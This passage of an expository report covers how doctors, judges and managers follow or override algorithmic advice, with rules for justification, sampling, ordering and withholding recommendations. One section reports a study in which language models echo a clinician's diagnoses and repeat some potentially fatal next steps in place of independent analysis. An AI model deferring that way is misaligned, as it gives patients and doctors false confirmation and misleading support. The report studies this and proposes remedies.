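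The distinction between reviewing outcomes and reviewing the decision process is useful for anyone designing a review. Suppose a doctor follows a tool's advice against a scan without opening the patient's file, and the patient stays well. A review of outcomes would find nothing wrong, while a review of the process would find that she never checked the file. Another doctor notices that the tool used an old blood test, overrides its advice and orders the scan, which shows nothing. A review of outcomes would count the scan as needless, but a review of the process might approve of her decision.

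Outcome accountability also has the problem of selective labels, because people answer only for the mistakes others can see. The bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* may be an example. They followed more advice to detain as an election approached, but misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that they got better at identifying dangerous defendants.

The flight simulators and the bail courts produced different results because the simulator experimenters knew every right answer and could hold people to account for either kind of error. In the courts, more accountability meant more pressure to avoid wrongful releases, the only kind of error voters could see. An organization that increases scrutiny without first correcting this imbalance may increase compliance errors.

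Reviewers who assess the decision process can judge a doctor's reasons for following a recommendation without knowing what would have happened if the doctor had overridden it. But the standard has to be neutral. A checklist that asks whether the doctor "gave due weight to the recommendation" will make overriding look like a lapse, even if reviewers apply it equally to both kinds of decision.

Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, mostly of non-automated tasks, in which accountability helped most when people knew about it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. People who know those views can simply say what the audience wants to hear. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla likewise warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating another party's preferences can make decisions worse. If a department head has announced that she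 expects doctors to follow the tool 95 percent of the time, asking them to justify their decisions to her will probably lead them to agree with the tool without thinking the decision through.

### When only one choice needs a reason

Requiring reasons for only one option can change behavior a great deal. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested such a rule in a randomized trial with 47 American practices and 248 clinicians. The software prompted clinicians for a written justification only when they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, and the justification then appeared in the patient's record.

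The trial measured prescribing at visits where the diagnosis did not call for antibiotics. Over 18 months, the rate fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent in practices with the justification prompt and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the control practices. The prompt therefore accounted for an extra fall of about seven percentage points. (Some practices also received one or both of the other interventions in the trial.)

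The one-sided rule was an advantage in this trial because the researchers had chosen visits where antibiotics were rarely appropriate, so discouraging prescriptions was nearly always right. An algorithm's advice is sometimes wrong, and a rule that requires reasons only for overriding it pushes people to follow it even then. The clinicians also had no recommendation tailored to each patient. The trial is good evidence that requiring reasons for only one choice can change decisions, but not that it helps people tell good advice from bad.

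New Jersey requires judges to explain in the release order why they departed from a risk assessment's recommendation, but not why they followed it. Other bail laws, including Kentucky's, contain the same kind of rule. These explanations let defendants and appeal courts see the judge's reasons for departing. But when a judge follows wrong advice, the rule leaves no reasoning for anyone to examine.

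One-sided rules may also fail to produce useful reasons. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six American veterans' hospitals. When the software warned of a critical interaction between two drugs, prescribers had to enter a reason to continue. In 53 percent of those cases, the entry gave no reason. The researchers judged only 20 percent of the entries useful to the pharmacists who checked the prescriptions.

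A mandatory justification box can therefore burden people who override the advice, yet neither improve their decisions nor inform anyone else. The antibiotic prompt may have worked better because colleagues could see the justification in the patient's record, while prescribers facing frequent drug alerts may have learned to type anything that dismissed them. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Cohen and colleagues studied federal probation officers who had to write a full justification for overrides and get a supervisor's approval. On average, the officers' overrides still made the risk levels less accurate.

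### Whether agreement needs a justification

Philosophers have argued about whether the one-sided rule is justified in principle. Kempt and Nagel defend a version of it for medical diagnosis in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*. Under their "rule of disagreement", a physician makes a diagnosis and an AI system then provides a second opinion. The physician may proceed if the two agree, but another physician has to break the tie if they disagree.

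Their argument starts from how human second opinions divide responsibility. A colleague whose mistaken advice causes a physician to err bears part of the blame, but a machine cannot. A machine may also be unable to explain its diagnosis as a colleague could, in which case the physician can't find out why it disagrees. When the AI system agrees, Kempt and Nagel think the physician needs neither an explanation nor someone to share responsibility, because the diagnosis has been checked.

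Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. They argue that a physician who asks for a second opinion already has to explain why she was unsure, why she chose that colleague and what she learned. They add that two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence. Without knowing the reasons, a physician cannot tell whether a matching answer supports her own. The same applies when the answer comes from a machine, so a physician who treats its output as confirmation has to be able to say why.

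Jongsma and Sand then give what they regard as a strong reason to reject the rule of disagreement. If disagreement calls for another physician, they argue, so does agreement. Every case would then need a second human opinion as well as the AI system's, which would make diagnosis slower.

Suppose that a physician and an AI system each get 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and that the physician decides before seeing the system's answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong in only two or three cases (own calculation). When they agree, the diagnosis is therefore almost certainly right, as Kempt and Nagel assume.

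Their mistakes may well be related, because the same faint shadow can mislead both. Suppose that they are both wrong in 20 cases:

| | Cases | Physician's mistakes among them | Share that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and AI disagree | 60 | 30 | 1 in 2 |
| Physician and AI agree | 940 | 20 | 1 in 47 |

Kempt and Nagel are right that disagreements are the best use of another physician's time, since half of them contain a mistake by the first physician. But agreement does not prove a diagnosis correct, as Jongsma and Sand rightly point out, because two-fifths of the first physician's mistakes are in agreements, which the rule would never send for review. This does not mean that both kinds of case need the same check. A physician can owe reasons for every diagnosis but need a colleague's opinion on only some, and an organization can review just some of the agreements.

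Jongsma and Sand's first argument is also weaker for software that reads every scan automatically, because nobody requested its opinion and there is no request to justify. Their point about coincidence still applies, and it becomes more serious when the physician sees the tool's answer first, because her agreement may mean only that she copied it. Kempt and Nagel recognize this danger and suggest software that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis.

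The rule of disagreement could still create a responsibility asymmetry. If a busy physician has to wait for a colleague when she keeps her own diagnosis, but can move on to the next patient when she adopts the machine's, she has a reason to adopt the machine's. Kempt and Nagel's original paper, as quoted by Jongsma and Sand, applies the rule when the machine contradicts the physician's "initial diagnosis." Read literally, this requires another opinion whether she then keeps her diagnosis or changes it. Adopting the machine's diagnosis would then save no time, as long as the software stores her first answer and she cannot edit it.

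In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases where a clinician and an AI system agree and are both wrong. The agreement can make the clinician more confident in the mistake. They also object to treating disagreement as a contest that either the person or the machine has to win.

Pozzi and colleagues' main example is an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, but the doctor, who can see that the patient is stable and has heard his worries about bleeding, prefers to monitor him. After seeing the recommendation, the doctor might settle on a shorter course of the drug. Calling another physician could delay urgent treatment, and that physician might propose a third option without resolving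 the disagreement. They conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement.

The shorter course in the example neither follows nor overrides the advice, so recording decisions only as "followed" or "overrode" is a practical problem. The example is a weaker objection to asking for reasons. A protocol that decides who wins a disagreement may well be too crude for such a case, but a short note explaining the shorter course leaves the decision to the doctor. If a hospital has no protocol, doctors will fall back on their existing incentives, including any fear of having to defend an override. In an emergency, the doctor can write the note once the patient is safe.

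### Sampling both kinds of decision

An organization can make the same demand after following and overriding without asking for 1,000 notes. Suppose that staff decide 1,000 cases, override the tool in 100 of them and need three minutes for each note (own arithmetic, here and below):

| Rule | Notes after overriding | Notes after following | Total notes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
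| One-sided: every override | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 hours |
| Fully symmetric: every case | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Random 20 percent of all cases | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10 hours |

Under the one-sided rule, overriding adds three minutes of work and following adds none. With a 20 percent sample, either choice adds an average of 36 seconds, so the extra work no longer favors following. Sampling requires twice as many notes as the one-sided rule but only a fifth as many as full symmetry.

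The sample also covers mistakes that the one-sided rule misses. Suppose the tool is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases and 40 of the 100 overrides are right. Staff then make 60 compliance errors and 60 rejection errors. Under the one-sided rule, they write notes on all the rejection errors and none of the compliance errors, whereas under sampling they write notes on about 12 of each. Reviewers would have to read 180 notes on followed advice to find those 12 compliance errors, which is an inefficient way to find individual mistakes. Sampling is meant to make people think about every case, because any case might be sampled. Someone who copies the tool's answer without looking has about a 1 percent chance of getting through 20 cases without having to explain one.

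The details of the draw determine whether the burden is really equal:

- The software should select cases at random before anyone decides them, so that changing the decision does not remove the note.
- Staff should know the sampling rate in advance but learn whether a case is in the sample only after entering a decision. If the software told them at the start, they could save their attention for the sampled cases.
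- They should write the note immediately, while they can still look at the evidence, and should be free to change their minds as they write. The software should keep both the original decision and the revised one.
- The sampling rate can vary with the difficulty of the case but not with the decision. A hospital could sample half of 200 cases in which the tool reports low confidence and a tenth of the other 800, for a total of 180 notes.

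Requiring a note for every override would bring the asymmetry back, even though developers can learn from the notes. Managers who want that information could instead ask for voluntary comments, or have an analyst read the records of overridden cases without involving the person who made the decision.

Sampling also makes estimates less precise. If 12 of the overrides described in 20 notes turn out to be mistaken, the true share of mistaken overrides could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The organization would have to combine several months of notes before drawing conclusions, and it should not judge individual staff on two or three.

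### A form that suits either decision

Even when both choices prompt the same question, someone who followed the tool can write "as recommended," while someone who overrode it has to build an argument. If an override note takes five minutes and an agreement note takes one, requiring notes for 20 percent of each kind of decision still leaves an average difference of 48 seconds. This is far less than the five-minute difference when every override needs a note and agreement needs none, but a form that doesn't accept the recommendation itself as a reason can reduce it further.

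The form below does this by asking about the patient and never about agreement with the tool. The answers are for two invented patients with headaches, and the tool recommended a scan for both.

| Question | Doctor who ordered the scan | Doctor who did not |
|---|---|---|
| What have you decided? | Scan today | No scan; see again in two weeks |
| Which finding, other than the tool's recommendation, most supports this? | Weakness in the left arm since yesterday | Same headaches for ten years; normal examination |
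| Which finding points most strongly the other way? | Normal scan three weeks ago | Patient is 67 |
| Which of the tool's inputs did you check? | Start of symptoms; correct | Start of symptoms; tool wrongly lists them as new |
| How likely is a scan to find something that needs treatment? | 30 percent | 2 percent |

Doctors answer the first question by stating the plan in their own words, so it also works when they follow only part of the advice, as with the shorter course of blood thinner. To answer the third, a doctor who agrees with the tool has to look for evidence against it. The fourth can expose faulty data, and it should include "none" as an option so that doctors who have checked nothing can say so.

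The last question helps measure the responsibility asymmetry. Without an asymmetry, doctors should order a scan above roughly the same probability whatever the tool recommends. If they order scans at 3 percent when the tool recommends one but decline them at 8 percent when the tool advises against one, the recommendation has moved their threshold. Doctors may adjust their estimates to fit their decisions, which would hide part of the difference.

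Reviewers should grade the notes without seeing the tool's recommendation, the answer about its inputs or the patient's later progress. They can check whether the findings are in the record, whether they bear on the decision and whether the doctor has addressed the strongest finding against it. The same three checks apply to both doctors in the table. If many notes contain identical phrases, which is likely given the drug-alert study, the hospital should shorten the form or sample fewer cases before trying to enforce better answers.

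None of the experiments above compared a one-sided rule with a symmetric one. The form and the sampling plan therefore rest on the model and on indirect evidence, and a hospital should test them before adopting them widely. The trial needs at least three groups: one that writes notes only after overriding, one that writes them for a random sample of all decisions, and one that writes none. Without the third group, the hospital couldn't tell whether an improvement over the one-sided rule came from the sampled notes or only from removing the extra work of overriding, which it could do by dropping notes altogether.

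## Presenting the tool as a second opinion or withholding its recommendation

A doctor who writes down her reasons after seeing the tool's recommendation may no longer know which of them she would have thought of alone. A hospital can avoid this by having her record her decision before it shows her the recommendation. In some cases it can show her no recommendation, so she has nothing to follow or override. Both designs protect her own judgment, but they can also cause her to miss good advice.

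### A new name or a new order

In a second-opinion workflow, the doctor makes a judgment before seeing the tool's advice. If a hospital only relabels the advice a "second opinion," the doctor still sees it first.

Calling the advice a "second opinion" might have some effect by itself, because doctors are used to disagreeing with colleagues, and rejecting a second opinion may feel less like breaking a rule than rejecting a "recommendation." In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, that would reduce D, the extra loss from wrongly overriding. But a new name leaves the prefilled order and the override form in place, and the file still shows that the doctor dismissed a warning. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, recommend using AI for second opinions, but their experiments varied when people saw the advice, not what it was called. The other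 timing experiments described here didn't vary the name either, so none of them is evidence for renaming the advice alone.

If the doctor records her decision before seeing the tool's recommendation, her decision becomes the default. Suppose she has entered "no scan" and the tool then recommends one. Following the advice now takes some effort because she has to reopen her entry, while overriding it takes none. If we count that effort as a loss of 0.2 and either mistake as a loss of 1, the probability of disease below which she goes without a scan rises from 0.50 to 0.60 (own arithmetic). She will therefore decline the scan even if the advice has convinced her that disease is 55 percent likely. When only overriding took that much effort, the threshold was 0.40, so the new order reverses the asymmetry and encourages rejection errors.

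Regret may add to this effect. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing improved the results. The record also matters, because if a doctor gives up a right answer for wrong advice, the file will show that she was right at first. That prospect may discourage her from accepting bad advice, but also good advice, since she cannot always tell them apart.

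### Experiments on who goes first

Fogliato and colleagues tested the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the probability of each finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight entered provisional answers first, then revealed the AI's output and could revise their answers.

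They hardly ever did. The eight radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's. The table shows the results for the findings on which radiologists usually agree. (The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer.)

| | AI shown with the X-ray | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
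| Radiologist correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

When radiologists answered before seeing the AI's advice, the share of wrong advice they overrode rose by four percentage points, and the share of right advice they overrode rose by two. The AI was right about 94 percent of all findings. If it was equally accurate on the findings compared here, answering first would prevent two or three compliance errors per 1,000 findings and add about 19 rejection errors (own arithmetic). If both errors are equally harmful, answering first breaks even only when the share of wrong advice overridden rises about 16 times as much as the share of right advice overridden. With so few radiologists, the differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect a net benefit.

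When radiologists saw the AI's answers made little difference for critical findings. Those who saw them immediately marked 67 percent of the critical findings the AI had flagged, compared with 65 percent among those who answered first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder for anything that could kill the animal, regardless of what the AI had flagged.

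Answering before they saw the AI's output also made radiologists less inclined to consult a colleague. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 6 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent among those who saw the output from the start. A hospital that wants another physician to review disagreements should therefore not rely on the doctor who disagrees to request it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons for disagreeing with the AI about critical findings, but then only those who override the AI would have to justify their decisions.

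Agudo and colleagues found almost the opposite, with people readily abandoning their first judgments. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also assessed each defendant, and its assessment contradicted the statements in the last case. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment. The others saw it first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment.

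| Share correct in the case where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

The new order did much more for people's own judgments than for their final decisions. After seeing the AI's assessment, only 43 percent of the people who judged first made the right final decision. That was nine points more than in the other group when it confirmed or modified the assessment, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 moved to or stayed at "medium" (own arithmetic), which was also wrong. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged first made better judgments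 of their own. But after confirming or modifying the AI's assessment, only 31 percent of them got all three cases right, compared with 30 percent of the others at the same step.

The screen design may explain part of the contrast with the radiologists. A radiologist's provisional answers stood unless she changed them. In the guilt experiments, the AI's assessment was the default, even for people who had already judged the case. They could accept it with one click, but to restore their own answer they had to click "modify" and choose from a list. The participants were also laypeople, who had less reason than a radiologist to trust their first impression. Yet Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and changed their own in only a minority of cases.

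*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the most favorable result, from an experiment in which physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some saw the AI's advice along with the clinical information, some saw it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received no advice. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least. The physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Since their overall accuracy was highest, any increase in rejection errors was too small to cancel the benefit.

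The paper attributes this to more thorough reading of the clinical information and closer attention to the AI's reasoning. The veterinary radiologists had less reasoning to examine, because their tool gave only a probability and a triangle. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful than usual. Seniority could matter too. *The Devil’s Advocate*, which draws on an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), argues that late advice makes contradictions more noticeable and can threaten senior experts' professional identity.

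A hospital that adopts this order can avoid making either answer the default. When the doctor and the tool disagree, the screen could show both answers with neither selected, and she would choose again, with one click for either. When they agree, she would need no extra step. The software should store her first answer, but managers should keep it out of performance reviews so that changing her mind does not count as admitting a mistake.

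### An alert after the reading in German breast screening

Breast-screening software in Germany prompts radiologists to make a fresh choice of this kind. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when radiologists could use AI in this program in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

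The software had two functions. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" before anyone read them, and it had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. The safety net gave no alert until the radiologist had judged the examination normal. It then marked the suspicious area and asked her to accept or reject the suggestion. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, this led to the following results:

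| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their reading after 48 percent of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists revised about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Cancers found after accepted alerts made up 12 percent of all cancers found in the AI group. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38 percent had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all women recalled in the AI group (my calculation from the published counts).

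Several features may have made radiologists more willing to change their minds. The software alerted them only when its confidence was high, and it showed them where to look. Accepting an alert was a small step, because it sent the case to colleagues and did not by itself recall the woman. Rejecting one left the radiologist solely responsible for dismissing the warning. Some of the 48 percent may therefore reflect fear of blame as well as persuasion. If so, having radiologists commit to a judgment first had not removed the original asymmetry between following and overriding the advice.

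Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out whether the radiologists missed any cancers. Until then, selective labels make it impossible to calculate what share of correct advice the radiologists rejected. The researchers state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist reading the same images may have caught some. Sixty-one of the 204 were early cancers confined to the milk ducts, not all of which would have become dangerous.

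The safety net also gives no alert when a radiologist wrongly calls a healthy woman's images suspicious. The "normal" tags may reduce such mistakes, but radiologists see this advice before they read the images. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may exploit automation bias. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among examinations tagged "normal".

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for examinations tagged "normal" and returned to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software let them enlarge all four images at once. The women whose examinations were read with AI therefore differed from the other women before anyone read their images. To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the radiologists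 involved and the AI's rating.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the increase in cancers found was 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8). Several checks supported the weighting, including a placebo comparison that showed almost no effect, as it should. But weighting can balance only what the researchers measured, and it changed the recall result from an increase to a slight decrease. A randomized trial would not depend so heavily on weighting.

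Even a perfect correction would show only the effect of the whole package, including the tags and alerts. No group saw the alerts before reading the images, so the study cannot show that presenting them afterwards works better. The counts of accepted alerts are more direct evidence, because a radiologist who had just called an examination normal would rarely have changed her mind at that moment without a prompt. These counts show that professionals will revise a recorded judgment under some conditions, which the veterinary experiment alone might cast doubt on.

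### When a language model repeats the doctor's opinion

The mammography software rates the images without access to the radiologist's opinion. A language model bases its answer on the text it receives, which may include the doctor's opinion along with the case. If the model repeats that opinion, the doctor will mistake the repetition for independent support.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first received the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the case with a clinician's lists and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 66 percent without the clinician's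 lists to 94 percent with them. For next steps, the share rose from 20 to 54 percent.

When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it an average of 20 percentage points more often than they had alone. When the list left it out, they included it an average of 5 points less often, but the drop varied widely between models. It was 30 points for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, some of which expert raters considered potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11 percent.

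An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem. Suppose again that a physician and an AI system each get 950 of 1,000 diagnoses right and are both wrong in 20 cases. Working independently, the system contradicts 30 of the physician's 50 mistakes. If it is instead given her answer first and copies it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, 15 of its right answers become wrong and 15 of its wrong answers become right. Its accuracy is still 95 percent, but it now contradicts only 15 of her mistakes (own arithmetic).

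Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested this way. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 percent. A hospital that uses a model for second opinions can also have the software generate and store the model's answer before the model receives the doctor's. This requires care with the patient's record, because a referral that reads "suspected stroke" already contains an opinion. If the doctor then discusses the case with the model, the screen should keep the original answer visible, since some models change their answers when a clinician argues with them.

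Withholding the doctor's opinion from the model may also withhold observations that appear only in her notes. The software could therefore produce one answer without her opinion and another with it. If the first answer matches her opinion, that is evidence that she may be right. The second may be more useful for planning treatment.

### Leaving out the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess let an algorithm recommend either of two options or give no recommendation. Based on their earlier model, they suggested withholding advice to remove the penalty for deviating from it. In their later paper, they give a separate reason for withholding advice, which depends on the mistakes people make without it.

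Take a group of applicants who look the same to the algorithm and whom managers would hire without advice. A share m of those hires would be mistakes. If the algorithm recommends "do not hire," each manager who follows it saves c_II if the applicant is bad and loses c_I if the applicant is good. Suppose that managers follow the advice κ times as often when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. The recommendation then does more good than harm if

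κ × m × c_II ≥ (1 − m) × c_I,

which is the same as

m ≥ c_I / (c_I + κ × c_II).

The same reasoning gives a threshold for recommending "hire" to managers who would have turned the applicant down. If neither recommendation meets its threshold, the algorithm should give none. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule has the best guaranteed result under their assumptions. These include that a recommendation never pushes people toward the opposite choice, and that the decisions people make for themselves get no worse, on average, once the algorithm is in use.

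Responsibility affects how much advice the algorithm should withhold because it changes κ. A manager who follows advice only when she has no good reason to object has a high κ, while one who follows nearly everything because she fears blame has a κ close to 1. In the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, 43 percent of the "type A" applicants whom people hired without advice were bad. With equal costs and a κ of 1, the threshold for advising against these applicants is 50 percent, so the algorithm should give no recommendation. If κ is 2, the threshold is 33 percent, so the algorithm should advise against hiring them (own arithmetic). The algorithm should therefore withhold more advice when people follow it more indiscriminately.

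The experiment, in which participants saw only an applicant's role and the algorithm only a personality type (A to E), compared several ways of doing this. Engineering applicants were always good, and participants could see this in a chart. An algorithm working alone would hire everyone of type E, because most of them were good. But most of the type E applicants for other roles were bad, and participants would probably hire the engineers whatever the algorithm recommended. Some participants therefore used an algorithm that advised against type E. Others used versions that gave no recommendation for types B and C. The table shows the share of correct decisions, with about 240 people behind each figure:

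| | Recommendation for every applicant | No recommendation for types B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends hiring type E | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Algorithm recommends not hiring type E | 81.6% | 80.1% |

People without an algorithm got 69.5 percent right. Withholding some recommendations raised accuracy with the standard algorithm by 2.6 percentage points. When the advice already took into account what participants knew, withholding made no significant difference, and the best result came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation.

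That algorithm was right about 18 of the 25 applicants, one fewer than the standard version. But people overrode 63 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 41 percent for the standard version, and 11 percent of its right ones, compared with 13 percent (own arithmetic, here and in the next paragraph). Many of its mistakes concerned engineers, and participants could easily recognize those. This design is one of the few that improved both percentages, and it did so without changing the order, the effort or the penalties.

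Withholding a recommendation is also different from admitting uncertainty. The algorithm withheld its recommendation for types B and C, where "hire" would have been right four times in five, but still made recommendations for types A and E that were right only three times in five. It gave no advice about B and C because people could do well there using the role alone, so displaying "don't know" would have misinformed them.

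People did not make full use of what they knew. Those without advice tended to hire in proportion to the share of good applicants in each role, though picking the likelier option every time would have worked better. Many also misunderstood the algorithm. Of the 961 people who used one, 376 got at least one question about it wrong, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

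The experiment does not show whether withholding the recommendation reduces fear of blame. Participants could earn a two-dollar bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct, and nobody reviewed their overrides. The gains therefore came from using information better. To test the effect on fear of blame, a hospital would have to compare withholding the recommendation with displaying it among staff who answer for their decisions, and ask them how responsible they feel.

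When a tool gives no recommendation, the person loses the information it would have provided about the case. The participants lost little because their screen listed which personality types received which output, so they could infer from a missing recommendation that the applicant was type B or C. A doctor without such a list cannot tell whether the tool detected nothing worrying, produced an inconclusive result or failed to run. Withholding some recommendations can also make people rely more on the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Noti and Chen in which people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time. This makes mistakes in the remaining advice more dangerous, although it helps when that advice is right.

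### Showing the evidence without a verdict

A less drastic option is to keep the tool's estimate on the screen and remove only the recommendation. The X-ray experiment gives an idea of how much difference this could make, because the red triangle appeared abruptly at 60 percent while the estimate beside it changed only slightly:

| AI's estimated probability | Finding marked, AI shown with the X-ray | Finding marked, radiologist answers first |
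|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 percent, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60 to 65 percent, triangle | 48% | 40% |

Radiologists who answered first rarely changed anything after seeing the triangles, so their 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The rise was 28 points among those who saw the triangles from the start, which leaves about 13 points attributable to the triangle itself (own arithmetic). This second group also marked fewer of the findings just below the line than the first group did, so they may have treated a missing triangle as advice not to mark a finding. Albright's results from Kentucky also suggest that the recommendation itself has an effect, because judges there already had the risk predictions when the recommendation changed their decisions.

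A hospital could therefore show a doctor that a scan has a 12 percent chance of finding something that needs treatment, along with the symptoms behind the estimate, and leave out "scan recommended." She would then have to decide whether 12 percent is enough, without knowing what chance the hospital considers high enough to justify a scan. One doctor may scan at 5 percent and another at 20, so similar patients would receive different care. The hospital could publish a cut-off of 10 percent to make decisions more consistent, but any doctor who saw 12 percent would then know that the hospital recommends a scan.

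## Showing people the results of following wrong advice

Staff at a hospital or court learn how far to trust a tool's advice partly from what happens afterwards, however the advice is presented. That experience can mislead them because they find out about only some of their mistakes. Outcome feedback can correct this, but showing people a tool's mistakes can also provoke algorithm aversion.

### Which mistakes come back

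Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool recommends jail for 100 defendants. The judge follows the advice in 80 cases and releases the other 20 defendants, five of whom commit new offenses. Of the 80 in jail, 40 would have stayed out of trouble if she had released them. The judge knows only about the five mistakes she made by overriding the tool. She was wrong in a quarter of the cases where she overrode it and in half of those where she followed it. If she learns only from what she can see, she will override less, even though her overrides were more often right.

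This is the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises wherever an organization screens people in or out. The table shows what the decision-maker learns when the tool recommends the option that hides the outcome.

| | Bail: "jail" | Hiring: "do not hire" | Breast screening: "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | Nothing | Nothing | The woman stays well |
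| Followed wrong advice (compliance error) | Nothing | Nothing | Cancer appears months or years later, perhaps at another clinic |
| Overrode wrong advice | The defendant stays out of trouble | The new worker does well | Further tests find cancer |
| Overrode right advice (rejection error) | The defendant offends | The new worker does badly | Further tests find nothing |

The pattern reverses when the tool recommends releasing, hiring or recalling someone. A judge who jails a man against advice to release him never learns whether he would have offended, but if she follows the advice and he offends, she hears about it. Missing outcomes therefore favor the option whose mistakes stay hidden, and they make overriding look too risky only when the tool recommends that option. In court that is the cautious option, jailing the defendant, but in breast screening it is the risky one, calling the images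 normal, because that ends the investigation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk tool's output at randomly selected hearings. The judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. When the judge set cash bail, the researchers could not observe how the defendant would have behaved without it, since a defendant who pays bail goes free but has a financial reason to turn up for trial.

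A court could estimate how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released by looking at similar defendants whom other judges released. But the judge may have noticed something the file does not record, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) allows for an unobserved factor that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises another problem with the standard corrections, which is that when judges agree that a certain kind of defendant belongs in jail, there may be no released defendants to compare him with. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) adds that every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on unverifiable assumptions, and that the choice of method changes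 how the resulting models behave. A court can still give its judges a rough range for the share of jailed defendants who would probably have behaved, but it should not tell a judge that any particular jailing was a mistake.

### A feedback report that covers both kinds of error

Where staff can learn the right answer, or experts can judge it, an organization could produce its feedback like this:

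1. The software selects the same share of followed and overridden cases at random, as it would when sampling cases for written reasons.
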